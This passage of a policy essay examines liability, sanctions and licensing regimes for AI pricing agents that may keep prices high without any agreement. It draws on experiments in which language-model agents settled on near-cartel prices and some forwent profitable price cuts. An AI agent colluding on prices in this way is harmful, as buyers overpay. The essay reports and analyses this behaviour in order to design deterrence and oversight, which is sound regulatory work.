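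For A, care means testing the agent, limiting its permissions and watching its prices. The level of activity is how many products the agent prices, how often it reprices them, and whether A uses an agent at all. Suppose an untested agent has a 30 per cent chance of settling on the high price in any quarter, and testing cuts this to 10 per cent. The buyers' expected overpayment falls from $300,000 a quarter to $100,000. Under negligence, A can ignore the remaining $100,000 once it has tested the agent. Under strict liability, A would have a reason to leave some products to a human manager if using the agent for them saved little.

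Shavell's analysis also covers victims, who may take fewer precautions if someone else always pays for the harm. This is a serious drawback when the victims are pedestrians, but buyers who face the same high price from both sellers can do little except buy less.

A driver gains nothing from a road accident, but collusion earns A an extra $0.4M in every quarter of high prices. If A expects to pay less than that, no liability rule gives it a reason to take care.

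### Why negligence is weak without an accepted test

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an email. The user can foresee that the agent will write and send one, and might be liable if the message is defamatory. Many other things an agent could do are much harder to foresee. According to the paper, negligence is likely to become more useful as the dangers of agents become better known.

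The standard of care is a bigger obstacle, because a court usually compares the defendant with others in its industry, and operators of pricing agents have no settled practice. The nearest thing to one in the UK is the CMA's list of suggested steps: auditing the input data and statistical methods, stress-testing the wording of prompts, and adding explicit constraints against collusion. The list doesn't specify which rival agents to test against, for how long, or what price counts as a failure.

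Those details can change the result. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents colluded far less among themselves than when mixed with Gemini agents. If A's agent ran on DeepSeek's model and A tested it in good faith against copies of itself, A would learn little about how it would behave in a market where rivals used Gemini.

An operator that did no testing also has a defence. The buyers must show that proper care would have prevented their loss, and A can reply that its agent would have passed any test then in use. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but only if they can point to a precaution that plainly works. Kolt cites a related argument by the legal scholars Lemley and Casey that the law can efficiently deter only behaviour that someone can predict.

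Negligence would work better against an operator that ignored what its own monitoring showed. If A's dashboard showed for six months that neither seller ever undercut the other, a court could ask why nobody investigated, even without a technical standard.

### When collusion stops paying

Let G be a seller's gain from a quarter of collusion, S the total sanction for that quarter, and p the probability that the seller eventually has to pay it. The seller keeps G in any case and pays S with probability p, so it expects to make G − pS. Collusion stops paying when

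p × S ≥ G

Each seller gains $0.4M a quarter. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the sanction must therefore reach $2.0M per seller per quarter. The 20 per cent is an assumption, because no one can count undetected cartels.

American law lets private claimants recover three times their loss. The buyers' $1.0M becomes $3.0M, or $1.5M per seller if the two share it equally. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, each seller expects to pay $0.3M and still gain $0.1M a quarter from colluding. Treble damages alone deter collusion only if the chance of detection reaches about 27 per cent.

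European damages compensate buyers without multiplying their loss, so each seller's equal share is $0.5M. Damages alone would then deter collusion only at 80 per cent detection. At 20 per cent, fines would have to make up the other $1.5M, and the law may not allow fines that large. In the UK, the CMA can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover. Suppose A colludes for two years and its $4M annual profit is a tenth of its turnover. The largest fine is then $4M and A's share of the damages is another $4M, but the total needed to deter A at 20 per cent detection is $16M.

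Delay makes the shortfall worse. With the discount factor of 0.9 per quarter used earlier for A, a $2.0M sanction paid two years later deters A only as much as about $0.86M paid today. The delayed sanction would have to be about $4.6M to deter A as much as $2.0M paid today.

The formula also assumes that A chooses whether to collude. More often, an operator chooses how much to spend on preventing collusion, and a larger sanction is needed to make that spending worthwhile. At $2.0M, the expected penalty equals the gain from collusion, so A has no reason to pay for a test. Suppose a test costs $20,000 a quarter and reduces the chance of collusion from 30 to 10 per cent, as before. A will pay for it only if a colluding quarter leaves A at least $100,000 worse off on average. At 20 per cent detection, that requires a sanction of $2.5M.

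The probability p includes the chance that a court finds a breach of the law. Under current law, that chance is close to zero for agents that only watch each other's public prices, and multiplying the damages does not raise it.

### Harm that needs both agents

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the loss would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct. This test works with two sellers, because neither could have kept the price high if the other had competed. Each seller is therefore a cause of the whole $1.0M, even though it supplied only some of the goods.

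For its comparison, however, the court should imagine A still in the market but using an agent that competed. If it imagined the market without A, B would be a monopolist and the price might be even higher, so A would appear to have helped the buyers.

The test becomes less reliable with more sellers. Suppose four sellers charge the high price, and any three would have kept it up even if the fourth had competed. Each seller can then argue that buyers would have overpaid whatever it did, and if a court accepted this argument from all four, it would find that nobody caused the loss. One solution is to hold a seller responsible if some group of the sellers could sustain the price with it but not without it. Cartel law avoids the problem because the agreement makes the sellers jointly responsible. A strict-liability rule for agents that never agreed would need to specify how to decide causation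 in these cases.

Anita Srinivasan, writing as a law student for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a different case, in which one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, and no person chose the combination. A claimant who cannot see what passed between the agents has little chance of showing which one caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame. She suggests that legislators choose between making every developer liable for all of the harm, dividing liability by fault, and presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible.

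That presumption suits a chain of agents working on one task, but not A and B, whose agents compete and have no coordinator. Making A and B each liable for the whole loss fits better, because the buyers would not have to work out which agent moved first.

Contracts between A and its developer will not settle the matter either, because they do not bind the buyers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open how such contracts would interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several AI agents are involved.

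### Collecting the whole loss from one seller

Under *joint and several liability*, the buyers can collect the full amount from either seller. *Contribution* is the right of a seller that has paid more than its share to recover part of the payment from the other. The EU and the United States both apply joint and several liability to cartels, but they differ on contribution.

Article 11 of the EU Damages Directive lets a firm that has paid damages recover a contribution from the other firms according to their "relative responsibility" for the harm. If A pays the buyers $1.0M and the two sellers are equally responsible, A can recover $0.5M from B. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a firm liable for antitrust damages cannot claim contribution from the others, so A could pay the entire $3.0M and B nothing.

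The American rule pressures defendants to settle. Suppose the buyers settle with B for $0.3M. Courts deduct that sum from the trebled damages, so A owes $2.7M if it loses at trial. Defendants sometimes protect themselves by agreeing in advance how to share a judgment. A and B could do this after the buyers sue, although B would have less reason to sign if it expected a cheap settlement.

Refusing contribution can still improve deterrence. If the buyers always sue A because it is larger, then with a 20 per cent chance of detection A expects to pay $0.6M for each colluding quarter, which exceeds its $0.4M gain. A then competes, and B cannot keep the price high alone. If the sellers instead split the liability equally, each expects to pay only $0.3M, and neither stops colluding. But refusing contribution deters A only if A knows in advance that it will be the target, and it does so by letting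 B, which is equally responsible, avoid payment.

The Directive makes two exceptions to liability for the whole loss. A firm that has received immunity for reporting the cartel is liable to its own direct and indirect customers, and to other victims only if they cannot obtain full compensation elsewhere. A small or medium-sized firm is liable only to its own customers if its market share was below 5 per cent and the normal rule would ruin it financially. It loses this protection if it led the infringement, coerced others or had broken competition law before. Carsten Koenig works through numerical examples of the rules and finds them fairly clear at first sight but complex to apply, particularly when some of the firms qualify for an exception.

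### When the leader loses and the follower profits

Dividing damages among sellers is harder when their agents had different roles in raising prices. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents led prices up, and the DeepSeek agents priced just below them and earned more. Suppose, in a more extreme hypothetical case, that seller A's agent keeps its price high while seller B's agent stays slightly below it and takes most of the sales. A earns $0.5M a quarter, $0.1M less than it would by competing, and B earns $1.5M, $0.9M more than it would by competing. A's customers overpay by $0.25M and B's by $0.75M.

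The table shows four ways to divide the buyers' $1.0M loss. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns compare each seller's profit, after it has paid, with what it would have earned by competing.

| Basis for dividing the loss | A pays | B pays | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Who led the price up | 1.00 | 0 | −1.10 | +0.90 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
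| Overpayment by each seller's customers | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| Each seller's gain | 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Only dividing liability by gain leaves B with no profit from the arrangement. It also targets the firm whose incentives most need to change. B has no reason to end the arrangement, while A is already losing money and would probably replace its agent if it understood what was happening.

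B would object that it only followed the market price, which sellers may normally do. The objection is strong if B's agent had no information about A's agent and would have charged less if A had. It is weaker if B's records show that its agent found a profitable price cut but rejected it to avoid a price war. Dividing liability by gain also requires knowing what each seller would have earned by competing, while calculating what each seller's customers overpaid requires only sales records and one estimate of the competitive price. The overpayment is therefore a reasonable starting point, which a court could adjust if one seller had plainly designed the scheme.

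The term "relative responsibility" is broad enough to allow any of these approaches. The small-firm exception is less flexible, because a firm that "led" the infringement cannot use it. If A were a small seller whose agent always opened at a high price because of its underlying model, a court would have to decide whether a default setting can count as leading. It would make more sense to apply the word only to firms that intended to get others to join.

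### Raising the chance of detection

A higher detection rate strengthens deterrence, as a larger sanction does. If detection rises from 20 to 30 per cent, each seller's $1.5M share of treble damages becomes enough to deter collusion. Authorities try to raise the rate by rewarding firms and individuals who report cartels.

Firms that report a cartel they belong to can be rewarded with leniency. The CMA's *Cartels* (2025), which announced new guidance that October, reports nearly 250 leniency applications over the previous 12 years. Cases with leniency applicants led to more than £355 million in penalties and the disqualification of 24 company directors. The CMA's cartel cases are fairly evenly split between those with an applicant and those without.

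The new guidance lists algorithmic collusion among the conduct for which firms can seek leniency. Only the first firm to come forward before an investigation starts is guaranteed immunity from fines, along with protection from prosecution, director disqualification and exclusion from public contracts. A firm that comes forward first, but after the CMA has started investigating, should not expect a discount above 75 per cent on its fine.

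This could destabilise collusion between A and B if their agents exchanged messages. Both operators would have the messages in their logs, so A's manager would know that B's manager might find them and report the collusion first.

Individuals can receive rewards for reporting collusion. The CMA offers up to £250,000 to anyone who reports an illegal cartel, including one run through algorithms. In the United States, a whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money collected if fines or other recoveries reach at least $1 million. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* announced a $1 million reward on 29 January 2026. The reward followed a report about EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles, which agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine.

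Employees at a company that EBLOCK had acquired gave another firm access to bidders' confidential information and agreed with that firm on maximum bids. The conspirators also commissioned software that placed fake bids in the names of real dealerships. Although the scheme was partly automated, people knew about all of it and could report it.

Glad argues that rewards create a second race to report, between a company and its own staff, which matters particularly for algorithms. Perhaps only a handful of executives know about a traditional cartel, but engineers, data scientists, product managers and sales staff may all see how a pricing tool works. If a company spends weeks deciding whether to confess, one of these employees could already have gone to the authorities.

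The American programme might not cover some collusion between pricing agents. The Justice Department runs it with the Postal Service and describes it as covering crimes with a connection to the US mail. The conspirators in EBLOCK's case had sent documents by mail, but a scheme carried out entirely between two agents might not involve the mail.

### Who can confess when nobody knew

A firm can sometimes confess to conduct it discovered late. If A's manager reads the logs and finds that A's agent proposed a price of $20 to B's, A can stop the agent and take the logs to the CMA. The CMA no longer requires an admission at the start. A has to make one only when it signs a leniency agreement, so it has time to find out what happened. A's lawyer can also ask the CMA for confidential guidance on a hypothetical case without naming A.

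A has much less to offer if the collusion was purely tacit. The CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) limits leniency to agreements and concerted practices whose object is to restrict competition. Its examples include competitors that exchange confidential pricing plans through the provider of a shared algorithm, but not agents that only learn from each other's public prices. To sign a leniency agreement, A would have to admit to joining a cartel that may not have existed. The CMA notes that victims can base compensation claims on its infringement decisions, so a mistaken admission could be expensive.

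Firms that supplied the software may be better placed to come forward. The guidance makes leniency available in principle to a firm that facilitated a cartel between other firms, and a developer can see patterns across its customers that no single operator can. If the developer found that its product was passing A's planned prices to B, it could apply for leniency before either seller knew about it.

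An engineer at a developer might also notice that its product stops cutting prices whenever it competes with a copy of itself. But if no information changes hands and the conduct is lawful, there is no illegal cartel for the CMA to offer a reward for reporting, and no American fine from which to pay the engineer a share. An authority that wanted such reports would have to pay for useful evidence about a market, whether or not anyone had broken the law. It would also need a way to screen the reports, because many would describe ordinary high prices.

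### Operators that cannot pay

Sanctions deter a firm only up to the amount it can lose. If B has $0.5M that a court could seize, a $2.0M penalty costs it at most $0.5M, and colluding for a quarter is profitable unless the chance of detection reaches 80 per cent. Operators could exploit this by placing each agent in a separate company with few assets.

Joint and several liability protects the buyers if A can pay B's share. It also gives A a reason to worry about competing with a poor seller, although A cannot choose its competitors. If both sellers are poor, the buyers need someone else to pay. Kolt counts a firm's resources as one reason to hold it liable, and cites the legal scholar Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. These arguments suggest that the developer should pay, at least where its design contributed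 to the high price.

Compulsory insurance could also fund compensation, and insurers might charge less to cover tested agents. But insurance that covered the whole loss would weaken deterrence. A would keep its gain of $0.4M a quarter while the insurer paid the buyers, unless the policy excluded that gain or the premium rose quickly once prices looked suspicious.

Insurers have their own reasons to avoid covering collusion claims. They normally rely on claims being largely independent, but one update to a widely used model could change prices in many markets on the same day. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so many would not have paid for an overcharge even without the exclusion. Operators that want cover for collusion claims will have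 to look for it specifically and may not find it.

### What the EU's directives leave out

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers, including developers of AI systems, liable without fault. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

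The Directive nevertheless does not cover pure overcharges. It provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, and its preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. A buyer who paid $20 for something that should have cost $16 has suffered only economic loss. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so business customers would be excluded anyway.

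The Directive leaves other liability regimes intact, so a member state could still adopt a separate rule for pricing agents, and parts of the Directive would be useful models for it. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later through updates or machine learning within its control. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. After several years of published experiments, the developer of a pricing agent would struggle to argue that collusion was undiscoverable.

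The Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The directive would have let courts presume a causal link between an AI system and a victim's harm unless the defendant disproved it. It would also have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

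The withdrawn proposal would have helped buyers from A and B less than its title suggests. Retail pricing is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the disclosure power would probably not have covered A's agent. The presumption about causation would have helped buyers link the agent to the price, but not prove that A had done anything wrong. The Parliament's 2020 call for strict liability for operators was also limited to high-risk systems.

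### Over-deterrence and safe harbours

Large sanctions can harm competition if courts sometimes punish innocent firms. The CMA points out that pricing algorithms can reduce costs and help new sellers enter a market. An operator that fears a ruinous penalty imposed by mistake may give up a useful agent, or match its rivals' prices less often than a competitive seller should.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence directly. Let e be the probability that a court wrongly sanctions a seller that competes. Competing then costs eS on average, and collusion stops paying only when

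(p − e) × S ≥ G

If a colluding seller has a 20 per cent chance of being penalised (p) and an honest seller has a 5 per cent chance (e), the sanction must rise from $2.0M to about $2.7M. An honest seller would then expect to lose about $133,000 a quarter to wrongful penalties, more than a fifth of its competitive profit. A higher sanction would deter more collusion but also increase honest sellers' expected losses.

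One reply to this objection is a *safe harbour*, which would protect an operator from fines and multiple damages if its agent had passed an approved test and the operator had monitored it properly. If this reduced wrongful penalties to 1 per cent, the required sanction would fall to about $2.1M. Existing American practice offers no protection this definite. Prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme, including its checks on AI pricing tools, but Glad warned that even approval from the company's lawyers is no defence to a criminal antitrust charge.

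The protection would also shield some colluding sellers. If half of those that would otherwise be caught passed the test, the effective detection rate would fall to 10 per cent and the required sanction would rise to about $4.4M. Operators might search for agents that pass the test and still keep prices high, since these would be the most profitable. A broad safe harbour would in effect replace strict liability with negligence, using a test that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

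A narrower version would be easier to defend. It could remove fines and multiple damages but still require the operator to give up its gain and compensate buyers, so that the operator would not profit from letting a tested agent keep colluding once someone found the collusion. The protection should lapse when the underlying model changes, because the old test results may no longer apply. It should also lapse if the operator sees months of unusually steady prices and does nothing, since passing a test before launch does not excuse the operator from responding to what happens afterwards.

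## Licensing and registering agent deployments

Fines and damages come after buyers have overpaid, and current law rarely imposes either on sellers whose agents only watch each other's public prices. Under a licensing scheme, an authority could keep a seller's agent off the market until it passed a test, and could later withdraw the licence without proving that the seller had agreed on anything with a competitor. But "licensing AI agents" can refer to several different arrangements, some of which would do little to limit collusion.

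### What the licence would cover

| What needs the licence | Who applies | What an authority could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model | The model provider | How the model sets prices in standard test markets | Instructions, data and tools that others add later |
| The operator | Seller A | A's staff, records and ability to stop its agent | How a particular agent behaves |
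| A deployment in one sector | A, for a named agent and use | The agent as A has configured it, against likely rivals | Rival agents that arrive or change afterwards |
| The marketplace | The platform | Its monitoring and its rules for all sellers | Sales made elsewhere |
| The verifier | A private body that tests agents | Its competence and independence | Agents that nobody submits for testing |

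Licensing the model is the least precise of these options. One customer may use a model to write letters and another to set prices, so an authority that refused it a licence because of its pricing would also prevent much harmless use. Knowing the model is also not enough to reliably predict what an agent will do. Keppo and colleagues changed prices substantially by changing only how patient the agents were told to be.

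An operator licence would treat A somewhat like a stockbroker, and could ensure that A employs someone who understands the agent and can switch it off. A deployment licence would cover a specific agent in a specific use, such as pricing kitchen goods on one marketplace. It comes closest to the source of the harm but requires the most applications. If the marketplace held the licence instead, the authority would deal with one firm, which could see A's and B's agents together.

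A licence differs from three milder requirements. *Registration* requires an operator to record its agent, but the operator can start using the agent without waiting for approval. *Notification* only requires the operator to tell an authority that it uses an agent, and the authority can ask questions later. *Certification* is an examiner's statement that an agent met a standard on a certain date. It has the force of a licence only if a law or a marketplace excludes uncertified agents.

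Registration would let an authority see which agents interact in which markets, though it would not prevent overcharging by itself. At present, an authority would have to ask every seller for this information. It matters because in Lee's experiment, profits were near-competitive or near-cartel depending on which models were combined.

### Algorithmic trading in the EU

Financial regulators have long dealt with software that acts in a market with little supervision. The EU's main securities law, the MiFID II directive, covers such software in Article 17, in the part on authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms. The article applies when a computer determines some feature of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing. The rules still apply if a trader approves each order by hand, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European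 Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors.

MiFID II combines an operator licence with notification. An investment firm generally needs authorisation to do business, but not approval for each algorithm. It must notify the authority in its home country, and the one responsible for the trading venue, that it trades by algorithm. The home authority can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests at any time. The notification procedure varies by country, and FIA, a derivatives trade association, lists the procedures of 17 national authorities.

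The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard, sets out the detailed duties. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working under stress. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses.

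These duties continue after launch. The firm must record every material change to the software, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Once a year it must assess all its algorithms, write a validation report and fix any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, it must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Under the standard, it also needs *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, and must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order.

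The European Commission's standard for algorithmic trading leaves a firm fully responsible when it buys or outsources its software, and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If similar rules covered retail pricing, a seller could not avoid responsibility by blaming a product it had bought. Many small sellers could not meet these conditions with the pricing services they subscribe to today, because the supplier hosts the agent and reveals little about how it works.

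ESMA also gives the fullest official list of changes that should make a firm consider a new test. The list includes changing the algorithm's logic or limits, moving it to a new market, replacing a data feed or an outside supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. All of this applies readily to an agent built on a language model, except that A may not find out when its model provider changes something.

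The trading rules, however, exist mainly to prevent malfunctions, disorderly markets and manipulation. None of the tests just described checks whether prices stay high when an algorithm runs alongside competitors' algorithms, and two agents that both held their price at $20 for a year would look orderly.

Evidence of the rules' effect is limited too. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national authorities checked how firms used *pre-trade controls*, which block orders outside set limits. They found in 2024 that most firms had such controls but that practice was "often divergent and not always robust". Firms also disagree about what they must test. Some could treat their activity across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others could claim to have thousands. ESMA's non-binding definition of a strategy is a set of decision logic that pursues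 a defined objective and produces observable trading behaviour. A licensing authority for pricing agents would need its own definition, because A's agent might price 3,000 products under one general instruction but treat each differently.

### Approval for each algorithm in India

India requires approval for individual trading algorithms. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, set out the system in its February circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). A broker may offer its customers an algorithm only after the stock exchange approves it, and must seek approval again before changing it. SEBI calls part of this process registration, but it is a licence in the sense used here because the exchange can refuse.

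The exchange issues an identifier for each algorithm, and every order the algorithm sends must carry it. This allows the exchange to halt one algorithm while the broker's other customers go on trading. The exchange also has to test the algorithms in simulation and monitor them continuously.

SEBI makes the broker the principal and the firm that supplies the algorithm its agent. Both are firms, so the arrangement avoids the question of whether software can legally be an agent. SEBI does not regulate the suppliers directly, but each must be on the exchange's list of approved suppliers, and the broker must vet a supplier before doing business with it. The broker alone handles investors' complaints about algorithmic trading.

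A and its marketplace have no obvious broker between them. The marketplace could act as one if it let agents change prices only through its own interface and accepted responsibility for the agents it admitted. The developer could also do so if it hosted the agents and A only subscribed. Either firm would be easier to supervise than thousands of sellers, though it would want to be paid for taking on the risk.

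SEBI regulates opaque algorithms more strictly. It calls an algorithm a *white box* if users can see and reproduce its logic, and a *black box* if they cannot. A supplier of black-box algorithms must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each one. If the logic changes, the supplier must register the changed version as a new algorithm. Agents built on language models would almost certainly be black boxes. Angel One, an Indian broker, says registration takes ten working days for standard algorithms and seven for those with disclosed logic. An agent whose model changed every month would therefore be unavailable about half the time while awaiting approval, unless its old version could stay in use.

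According to Finsec Law Advisors, investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they send more than ten orders per second to an exchange. This threshold is sensible for finding the algorithms most likely to overload an exchange, but it would be a bad way to find colluding ones. Lee's agents reached near-cartel profits in markets where each chose a price only 200 times.

Brokers had difficulty preparing for the framework. SEBI planned to introduce it on 1 August 2025 but postponed it to October. SEBI (2025) then set a series of deadlines for brokers that were still not ready. It barred those that missed them from signing up new retail customers for algorithmic trading from 5 January 2026, and applied the whole framework to every broker from 1 April 2026. Mint's *Why are brokerages struggling to implement algo trading for retail investors?* attributes the delay mainly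 to the technical work, since brokers had to host the algorithms on their own systems, check the risk of each order and keep detailed logs.

The rules may also be changing who supplies the algorithms. Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* describes brokers developing their own products instead of relying on outside suppliers. Three brokers together already have about 59 per cent of active customers, so a few in-house algorithms could handle a large share of retail trading. Trading could also spread across more algorithms, because brokers that offered none before are now launching several. Mint does not report how many algorithms were in use before and after the rules.

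Some brokers may be looking for ways around the rules. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that the National Stock Exchange tightened access for retail algorithmic traders in November 2026 and warned brokers not to classify ordinary customers as "tech-savvy". That label is meant for investors who write their own algorithms, who are exempt from registration below the threshold. The warning does not show how common this misclassification is, and neither Business Standard's report nor Mint's coverage measures whether the framework has made trading safer or affected collusion.

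### The gap in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not list retail pricing as a high-risk use; the only pricing it lists is for life and health insurance. ESMA notes that the list also omits AI-based algorithmic trading, although the list is subject to annual review.

A review is unlikely to add A's agent to the list. The European Commission can add a use on its own only if the use falls within an area already listed and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Paying $20 for something that should cost $16 does not fit these criteria well. Even a listed system would be assessed for those risks rather than tested against rival agents. If A's agent negotiated directly with buyers, A might have to make sure they knew they were dealing with an AI system, but knowing this would not get them a lower price.

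### Registers, private regulators and levels of autonomy

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a register and a new kind of licence. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argue that governments should keep a register of the most powerful models. This could help an authority find out who is behind the model that A's and B's agents share. It would not show that either agent sets prices, so an authority concerned with collusion would need the register to list deployments too.

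In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and require firms to buy oversight from competing private regulators. For example, the government might specify that a pricing agent's collusion index must not exceed 0.2 in markets like the one it will enter. Each regulator would then develop its own way of checking this.

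Competition between private regulators has some appeal while nobody has a reliable test, because a regulator with a cheaper or more accurate one would attract customers. But A's developer might prefer a regulator whose test is easy to pass. The government would have to compare each regulator's approvals with what happened later, and could revoke a regulator's licence if agents it had approved kept turning up in markets with unexplained high prices.

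*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels by how independently they act, using British law on automated vehicles as its model. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. Liability begins to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they carry more of it at level 5, where people hardly intervene. Interface wrote the scheme to help courts and insurers allocate liability, but also suggests that the levels could inform risk-based regulation. An authority might, for example, require licences only from level 3 upwards.

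For collusion, a better criterion than autonomy would be whether the agent sets prices, bids or quantities in a market where it repeatedly meets the same few competitors. A simple program that matches any price cut within an hour has almost no autonomy, yet it can remove a rival's reason to undercut. An autonomy threshold would miss that program but could cover a highly autonomous agent that books travel for its owner and may never set a price.

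The comparison with vehicles is also a limited guide to who should hold the licence. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot steer and gains nothing from a crash, whereas an operator controls its agent and profits if the agent colludes. Shifting responsibility to the developer as agents become more autonomous would also give operators a reason to supervise them less.

### California's verifiers

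On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on private AI auditors. SB 813 provides for *independent verification organizations*, auditors that the state recognises as able to assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Both laws regulate auditors, and neither requires an operator to license or register its agent.

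SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the conditions for recognizing verifiers. An applicant must describe its qualifications and proposed methods. It may charge market rates to the firms it assesses, but may not accept a payment that depends on the result. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove verifiers, taking into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on a verifier's integrity or competence.

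These rules deal with the most obvious way to buy a favourable report. They do less about a verifier's incentive to win repeat business, since a developer may not rehire a verifier that fails its agent.

The law differs most from Hadfield and Clark's proposal in that nobody has to use a verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the law on behalf of its author, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. A developer whose agent prices competitively might pay for an assessment to reassure customers. But A earns more with an agent that keeps prices high, so A has little reason to look for one that has passed an assessment.

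According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. The advanced set could have included a test for tacit collusion, which is lawful. The final Act does not create the commission, and it defines the audits it covers as checks on the controls needed to comply with state law. A verifier might therefore examine whether a pricing tool shares competitors' data in breach of AB 325, but it would have nothing to report about an agent that had merely learned not to undercut a competitor.

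An assessment could still matter in court. Under SB 813, if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A could use the audit as evidence that it had taken care, while its buyers could argue that the audit tested the wrong thing. This is much weaker than a safe harbour, and probably better for a kind of test that is new and unproven.

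### What an anti-collusion licence could require

An authority could build most of a suitable licence from parts of these systems, although none was designed to limit collusion between pricing agents. Suppose A applies to use its agent to price one category of goods on one marketplace.

The examiner would first run the agent in simulated markets. Its rivals there should include copies of itself, the products other sellers on the marketplace use most, and a simple program that always undercuts by a small amount. The results for Lee's DeepSeek agents showed that testing against copies alone would not be enough.

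Each market needs enough runs as well. If two agents settle on a high price in one run out of ten, there is about a 12 per cent chance that this won't happen in any of 20 runs, and 29 runs are needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The runs must also be long, since agents that retaliate in the first 30 rounds may rarely do so later.

The licence would limit what A's agent may know about its rivals. A ban on confidential data is easy to justify, because A can compete without knowing B's planned prices. Limits on public prices are harder to justify, because a seller that cannot see its rivals' prices may not notice that it could win customers by cutting its own. A short delay in access to public prices might also achieve little. With the profits assumed earlier for A and B and a discount factor of 0.9, A would profit from undercutting B only if B remained unaware of the lower price for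 almost six quarters.

Experiments suggest that collusion between real agents is easier to disrupt than this calculation implies. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, agents priced much closer to the competitive level when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices. An authority could therefore try limiting how much price history an agent can use, and keep the limit only if tests showed that it lowered prices.

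A model update would trigger a new test. The model provider would have to promise to announce changes and to keep the old version available until the retest is done, a promise that a large seller might obtain but a small one probably could not. The authority could avoid this problem by licensing the developer's product and making the developer responsible for the retest. Agents that keep learning, or that keep notes for later use, can change without any update, so the authority would also have to decide how to treat them. Periodic retests with the agent's current memory would cover these cases.

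The duty to shut down needs more thought here than in finance. When an investment firm cancels its orders, they disappear from the market, but if A switches off its agent, its goods stay on sale at the last price the agent set. If that price is $20, the shutdown preserves the overcharge. The licence should therefore name a replacement for the agent, such as a manager who sets prices from costs and sales without consulting the agent's plan.

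Finally, A would need to know when the authority could suspend its licence. Reasonable grounds include failing a retest, concealing an update, using rivals' confidential data, giving false information to the examiner, and using the agent for products or marketplaces that the licence does not cover. Months of steady high prices should lead to an inquiry before any suspension, since costs may explain them. If A could not explain them and its agent kept forgoing profitable price cuts, the authority could suspend the licence without establishing that there was an agreement to collude. Suspension should apply to A as well as to the agent, so that A could not deploy a slightly altered copy instead.

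### Whether licensing would lower prices

The argument for such a licence has four premises:

1. Some agents will keep prices high without anything that a court would recognise as an agreement.
2. An examiner can identify many of these agents before they enter a market, or soon afterwards.
3. Sellers that are refused a licence for such an agent will set more competitive prices by other means.
4. Buyers will save more than licensing costs, including the cost of any competition it prevents.

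Simulations support the claim that agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but nobody knows how often deployed agents do so. It is therefore arguably too early to require every seller to get a licence. Registration is easier to justify because it would place little burden on sellers and would show where agents of the same few competitors meet, which is where an authority should look for evidence.

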